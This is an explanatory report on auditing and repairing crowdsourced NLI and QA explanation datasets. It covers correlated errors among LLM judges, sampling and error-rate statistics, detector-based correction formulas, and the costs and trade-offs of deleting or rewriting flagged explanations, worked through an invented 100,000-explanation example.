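Contradictory axioms are worse, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Given the axioms "every violin is an instrument" and "no violin is an instrument", the existence of a single violin allows a proof of any hypothesis. Faithful-Refiner checks for contradictions by having the prover try to prove "False". If the prover succeeds, the axioms conflict and the language model revises them. The claim about everything that women play would still pass this check, because it contradicts nothing else in the example.

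Few of the repaired explanations in the 2024 study were false. Human readers found no factual errors in those for e-SNLI or WorldTree. For QASC, they found errors in 2.27% of the explanations from GPT-3.5 and 1.82% of those from GPT-4, which is consistent with one out of 44 and one out of 55. One false sentence was that all tetrapods have four limbs, but snakes are tetrapods and have none. Because the readers checked text that a language model had rewritten, the study does not show how many false human-written explanations the prover would accept unchanged.

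### Judges that share the model's mistakes

A language model that checks facts could cover this weakness of the prover, but it may believe the same falsehoods as the model being trained. Using several judges helps only if their mistakes differ. If two judges miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the faulty explanations, and their misses have a correlation of *r*, then

share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

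Suppose two judges each miss 20% of the faults (an invented figure). If their misses are independent, both miss the same 4% of the faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 12%.

Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The overlap was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models, so replacing old judges with better ones may reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones more likely to be shared. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that more accurate judges are not necessarily more independent, and proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors tend to coincide.

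Using a different type of judge does not always prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for making judgments, and the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors that one of these models made. Some of these shared "errors" may be disagreements among the human raters. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested 15 open models with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes' errors overlapped at least as much as the errors in the models' answers.

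A judge from the same model family as the trained model can still be useful, even if the two share errors. By rejecting false explanations, it can keep the trained model from learning many new mistakes. It will rarely correct old ones, because when it accepts a false explanation that matches its own error, the trained model probably already makes that error too, and training will reinforce it.

The usual way of testing judges doesn't show how many errors they miss. Nahum and colleagues had experts review only the labels that the language models disputed and assumed that the others were correct. If the models and the original annotators made the same mistake, no expert reviewed it, so the study can estimate the judges' precision but not their recall. To estimate recall, people would also have to check a random sample of the labels that the models accepted.

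## How should a large set of explanations be audited and repaired?

An audit should begin with people judging a random sample against a written standard. A detector can then search the rest of the dataset, but even a good one flags many sound explanations, so someone should read what it flags before deleting or changing anything. Replacing flagged explanations with ones written by a language model is probably cheaper than paying people to rewrite them, but the evidence on whether the replacements are better is mixed.

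The example in this section is an invented NLI dataset with 100,000 explanations by about 1,200 writers. The auditor does not know at the start that 10,000 of the explanations are faulty.

### The standard and the sample

The auditor first writes down what counts as a fault. Here, an explanation is faulty if it says something false, supports a different label, is irrelevant to the label, gives no reason, or omits a reason needed to justify the label. Writers may leave out facts that every reader knows, so the crowdworker's explanation about the man and the truck passes. Judges also need a separate way to mark labels that look wrong, because otherwise they tend to fault the explanation instead. Trying the standard on about 50 explanations will usually reveal cases it does not settle.

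Next, the auditor draws 1,000 explanations at random, in proportion to how common each label is. If the three labels are equally common, each gets about 333. That is enough to detect a difference in error rates between labels as large as the one in e-SNLI, where entailment explanations were wrong far more often than neutral ones, but not a difference of two or three percentage points.

The same sample says little about most individual writers. Someone who wrote 86 explanations, the average in e-SNLI, will have about one in it. It makes sense to read extra explanations by the most prolific writers, but the auditor must then weight the results. Suppose the busiest writers produced 20% of the dataset and 25% of their explanations are faulty, compared with 6.25% of everyone else's. Reading 500 from each group and pooling them would give an error rate of 15.6%. The weighted rate is correct:

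0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.0625 = 0.10

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, point out that the usual calculations assume independent errors. Reading ten explanations by each of 100 writers would break that assumption, because a careless writer is likely to be wrong repeatedly. If errors by the same writer have a correlation of *ρ* and the auditor reads *m* explanations per writer, then

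effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With a correlation of 0.1, those 1,000 explanations would be worth only about 526 independent ones.

### Two judges

The choice of judge can affect an audit's result more than the size of the sample. In the statistical model that Chew and colleagues fitted to VariErr, a judge of average strictness would reject about 9% of typical explanations. A judge one standard deviation stricter would reject about 24%, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would reject about 3%. These figures are rough because they are based on four judges, but an audit with a single judge could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

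Two people should judge each explanation without seeing the other's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. The auditor should assign explanations to judges at random, because if a strict judge read all of one writer's work, nobody could tell whether a high error rate came from the judge or the writer. Publishing each judge's failure rate also helps. If one judge fails 5% of explanations and another fails 15%, the standard needs rewriting before anyone reads more.

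Suppose the judges find 100 faulty explanations in the 1,000. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of 8.3% to 12.0%, so the whole dataset probably contains between 8,300 and 12,000 faulty explanations. Klie and colleagues recommend an exact interval, which here is nearly the same, 8.2% to 12.0%. A sample of 100 with ten faulty explanations would give a wider interval, 5.5% to 17.4%. Klie and colleagues found that few annotation projects report an error rate, and none of those they found gave an interval.

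### Adding a detector

The auditor now runs a detector on all 100,000 explanations. Its recall is 80%, so it flags 8,000 of the 10,000 faulty ones. Its false-alarm rate is 10%, so it also flags 9,000 of the 90,000 sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 9,000 | 17,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 81,000 | 83,000 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **90,000** | **100,000** |

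Only 47% of the flagged explanations are faulty, because sound explanations far outnumber faulty ones. Of the unflagged explanations, 2.4% are faulty. This detector is better than any tested on VariErr, where GPT-4's top 100 labels give a recall of 36% and a false-alarm rate of 7%.

Neither 17% nor 47% is the dataset's error rate, but the auditor can work it out from the flagged share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for diagnostic tests. Flags come from two sources, faulty explanations that the detector catches and sound ones that it wrongly flags:

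flagged share = recall × error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

Rearranging this, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also does, gives

error rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

The answer's accuracy depends on the two rates used to calculate it. The table shows what the auditor would conclude from the same 17,000 flags after misjudging one of those rates.

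| Assumed recall | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (true) | 10% (true) | 10.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.8% |
| 70% | 10% | 11.7% |
| 80% | 5% | 16.0% |
| 80% | 15% | 3.1% |

Misjudging the detector's false-alarm rate by five points moves the estimate by six or seven points, while misjudging its recall by ten points moves it by less than two. The difference arises because the false-alarm rate applies to 90,000 sound explanations and recall applies to only 10,000 faulty ones. For this calculation, auditors therefore need to know the false-alarm rate more precisely than the recall.

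The auditor can estimate both rates from the 1,000 explanations that people have already judged, about 100 of them faulty and 900 sound. If *e* is the error rate, *r* the recall and *a* the false-alarm rate, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues give becomes

variance ≈ [(1 − *e*)² *a*(1 − *a*)/900 + *e*² *r*(1 − *r*)/100] / (*r* − *a*)²

This gives a margin of error of about 2.8 points, which is worse than the 1.9 points from the human verdicts alone. The formula therefore doesn't improve the estimate when a random sample of the same dataset is available.

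There is a better way to use the detector. The auditor can estimate the error rate separately for flagged and unflagged explanations and combine the two:

0.17 × 0.47 + 0.83 × 0.024 = 0.10

With the same 1,000 verdicts, this cuts the margin to about 1.5 points. Choosing 400 flagged and 600 unflagged explanations at random would cut it to about 1.3 points.

### Detectors that work better on some groups than others

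The formula can fail when auditors most want to use it, which is when they have measured a detector on one dataset and want to apply it to another without collecting more human verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how. The formula divides by the gap between recall and false-alarm rate, so a smaller gap magnifies any error in the numerator. The invented detector has a gap of 0.70. With a gap of 0.10, a one-point error in the flagged share would move the estimate by ten points.

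The gap can also differ between groups. When Fiedler had the model Mistral Large mark answers to biology questions, the equivalent gap was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In a simulation with a weak judge and two models with very different gaps, using the same rates to correct both models' scores gave a worse comparison than leaving the scores uncorrected. On real data, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

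The same thing could happen with labels. Suppose an auditor measures a false-alarm rate of 5% on neutral explanations, but the rate for entailment is 15%. If 20% of entailment explanations are faulty and recall is 80%, the detector flags 28% of them, and the formula with the 5% rate gives an error rate of 31%. An auditor who wants to compare labels or writers needs human verdicts on explanations from each group.

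### What to do with 17,000 flagged explanations

The table compares four repairs. It assumes that annotators take one minute to judge an explanation and three to write one, both invented figures, and that they earn $15 an hour, the rate Wiegreffe and colleagues paid. It also assumes that they recognise every fault they read and that 16.5% of their new explanations are faulty, a rate taken from a study described below.

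| Treatment of flagged explanations | Explanations left | Error rate afterwards | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 100,000 | 10.0% | $0 |
| Delete all of them | 83,000 | 2.4% | $0 |
| Read them and delete the faulty ones | 92,000 | 2.2% | $4,250 |
| Read them and rewrite the faulty ones | 100,000 | 3.3% | $10,250 |
| Rewrite all of them | 100,000 | 4.8% | $12,750 |

Rewriting every explanation costs the most of the four repairs and leaves the highest error rate, because it turns about 1,500 sound explanations into faulty ones. Reading the explanations first avoids this. For comparison, having one person read the whole dataset once would cost about $25,000.

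After deleting an explanation, the auditor can keep the label if it is correct and train on the example without an explanation, as Sun and colleagues did for some of their questions.

### Sending them to a second annotator

In collect-and-edit, a second person corrects the first person's explanation and keeps whatever was good in it. The best evidence on repair by people, however, comes from writing new explanations rather than editing old ones. Do and colleagues collected new labels and explanations for the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets of their image version of e-SNLI. Three workers handled each pair. Every batch of ten included one pair with a known answer, and workers could not submit the batch if they got that pair wrong.

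Before the repair, 57% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs in a sample of 100 were relevant to the image. Afterwards, 100 of the new explanations scored an average of 83.5%, and the 16.5% in the table is the remainder. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the first check covered all three labels and gave no partial credit, while the second gave partial credit and covered only pairs previously labelled neutral.

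The error rate for labels also fell, from about 31% to 12% in samples of 150 neutral pairs. The researchers still disagreed with 18 labels, and attributed 12 of these to ambiguous examples and 6 to mistakes by workers. A second annotator should therefore be free to question the label as well as the explanation.

Annotators who know that a detector flagged every explanation they review may change sound ones to justify their work. Mixing in some unflagged explanations, without saying which they are, would discourage this and provide another estimate of how many faults the detector missed.

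### Replacing them with a model's explanations

Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 write explanations and used people only to judge them. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each example, one by always choosing the most likely next word and four with some randomness. Three crowdworkers then said whether each explanation was acceptable.

All three raters accepted the first explanation for 46.3% of commonsense questions and 31.5% of NLI pairs. They accepted the randomly sampled explanations less often, at 25.1% and 11.3%. But for 79.5% of questions and 51.2% of pairs, the five explanations included at least one that all three accepted, so a good way of choosing among them would help a lot.

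The researchers trained a filter on the crowdworkers' verdicts to choose among GPT-3's explanations. On held-out examples, all three judges accepted its choice for 59.9% of commonsense questions, compared with 52.0% for the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. For NLI, the figures were 38.7% and 32.0%. The filter achieved only about a quarter to a third of the possible improvement.

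The method needs little human labour. The full set had about 19,000 verdicts per task, but the filter did nearly as well when trained on roughly 5,000, one per explanation. At one minute each, 5,000 verdicts would cost $1,250, plus the cost of running the models.

Crowdworkers preferred the filtered explanations to CoS-E's in 93.5% of comparisons and to ECQA's in 70.1%, though the ECQA result deserves little weight because agreement between raters was close to chance (0.05). On e-SNLI, they slightly preferred the human-written explanations, 49.9% to 43.2%.

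These figures are not error rates, because one doubtful rater was enough to make an explanation unacceptable. The filter also learned to predict what raters accept, which can differ from what is true. When it rejected GPT-3's first explanation of a commonsense answer, the one it chose instead gave more new information and supported the answer better, but raters found it less factual.

That leaves the main question for a repair unanswered. If a share *b* of the replacements is faulty and the model replaces all 17,000 flagged explanations, the final error rate is

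(2,000 + 17,000*b*) / 100,000

To match the 3.3% from reading and rewriting, *b* would have to be below about 8%. Current models might well achieve that on photo captions, but nobody appears to have measured it. Two people could test this by judging 300 replacements before the auditor replaces everything. The auditor can also reject all five candidates for a difficult example and send the example to a person. Wiegreffe and colleagues could not do this because they needed an explanation for every example.

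Newer studies mostly measure whether model-written explanations lead to better answers, not whether the explanations are correct. *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (2022) replaced the human-written explanations in prompts, one at a time, with ones sampled from a model, and accuracy often rose. On e-SNLI, prompts with human-written explanations led to lower accuracy than prompts with no explanations. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), adding human-written explanations to a prompt raised one Anthropic model's F1 score by 18% and lowered another's by 24%. Model-written explanations helped more consistently.

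*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) found that models often learn reasoning tasks better from model-written responses than from human-written ones. Replacing a human-written explanation with a model-written one could therefore raise a model's accuracy even if the replacement is no more correct. Anyone who does this should record which explanations they replaced, so that later users know the dataset is no longer entirely human-written.

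### Losing unusual but correct explanations

A false-alarm rate of 10% is an average, and the rate may be much higher for explanations that look different from the rest. Suppose 5,000 of the 90,000 sound explanations use an uncommon kind of reasoning and the detector flags 60% of them. Deleting everything it flags would remove 3,000 of these and reduce their share of the sound explanations from 5.6% to 2.5%, although the overall error rate would look much better.

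Stricter filters make this worse. When *EVADE* raised the score that an explanation needed to pass, the models at first discarded mostly labels that people also rejected, but above a threshold of about 0.7 they discarded many more labels that VariErr's annotators had confirmed. Above 0.8, the remaining labels matched the votes of 100 crowdworkers less well.

Filters can also change the mix of labels. *e-ViL* chose its filters partly to keep the dataset reasonably balanced, but they still removed more neutral examples than others. If the three labels were equally common at first, the filters removed about 29% of neutral examples, 26% of entailments and 18% of contradictions. Removing more neutral examples was partly deliberate, because neutral labels were wrong most often.

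An auditor can look for this damage by comparing the mix of labels, writers, lengths and types of reasoning in the dataset before and after filtering. For NLI, the auditor could use the eight types of reasoning in *LiTEx*. If one type loses far more explanations than the others, someone should read a sample of the removed ones. Reading flagged explanations before deleting them mostly prevents the damage, provided that the judges don't also mistake unusual explanations for wrong ones.

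### Checking the repaired dataset

After a repair, the auditor needs a new random sample, because people have already read the first one closely. If the auditor only needs to know whether the error rate is now low enough, Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. The auditor sets an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then reads explanations one at a time until the error count clearly indicates one or the other.

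This can save a lot of reading. Klie and colleagues simulated it on CoNLL 2003, a dataset for finding names in text, where 6.4% of sentences contain an error. With 1% as the acceptable error rate and 3% as the unacceptable one, the method reached a decision after about 92 sentences on average. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point would have taken at least 803. The saving was smaller for a dataset of film reviews with an error rate of 2%, which lies between the two limits, and the method needed about 460 to 630 reviews. A repair expected to leave 2.2% or 3.3% of explanations faulty would be similarly hard to judge against those limits.

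### Does cleaning improve the trained model?

No study appears to have trained models on the same human-written explanations before and after cleaning, then compared the explanations the models write. *EVADE* compared training sets before and after removing errors, but its models learned only from labels. Do and colleagues corrected their validation and test data but not their training data. Their model's accuracy was almost the same on the corrected labels (73.2%) as on the original ones (73.0%).

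Studies of other kinds of text are more encouraging. *AlpaGasus* (2023) used ChatGPT to score 15,000 human-written answers to instructions. A model trained on the roughly 3,000 highest-scoring answers beat both a model trained on all 15,000 and one trained on a random 3,000 on all four test sets. *CupCleaner* (2023) reports similar results for models that update code comments. Cleaning the training data improved almost every measure, and the cleaned data also worked better than a random selection of the same size.

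*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that in pretraining, where a model learns from huge amounts of general text, unfiltered web text beat every filtered version, given a large enough model and enough training. This is a reason for caution when filtering explanations, because it shows that removing poor text can also remove something useful. However, a model that learns to imitate a limited set of explanations has less other text to outweigh the bad examples.

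The missing experiment would be simple to set up with the invented dataset. Researchers would train the same model on four versions of it: the original 100,000 explanations, the set without the flagged explanations, the set without 17,000 explanations chosen at random, and the set with rewritten explanations. Every version should keep all the labels, so that only the explanations differ. Judges would need to read about 1,350 explanations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 7%.
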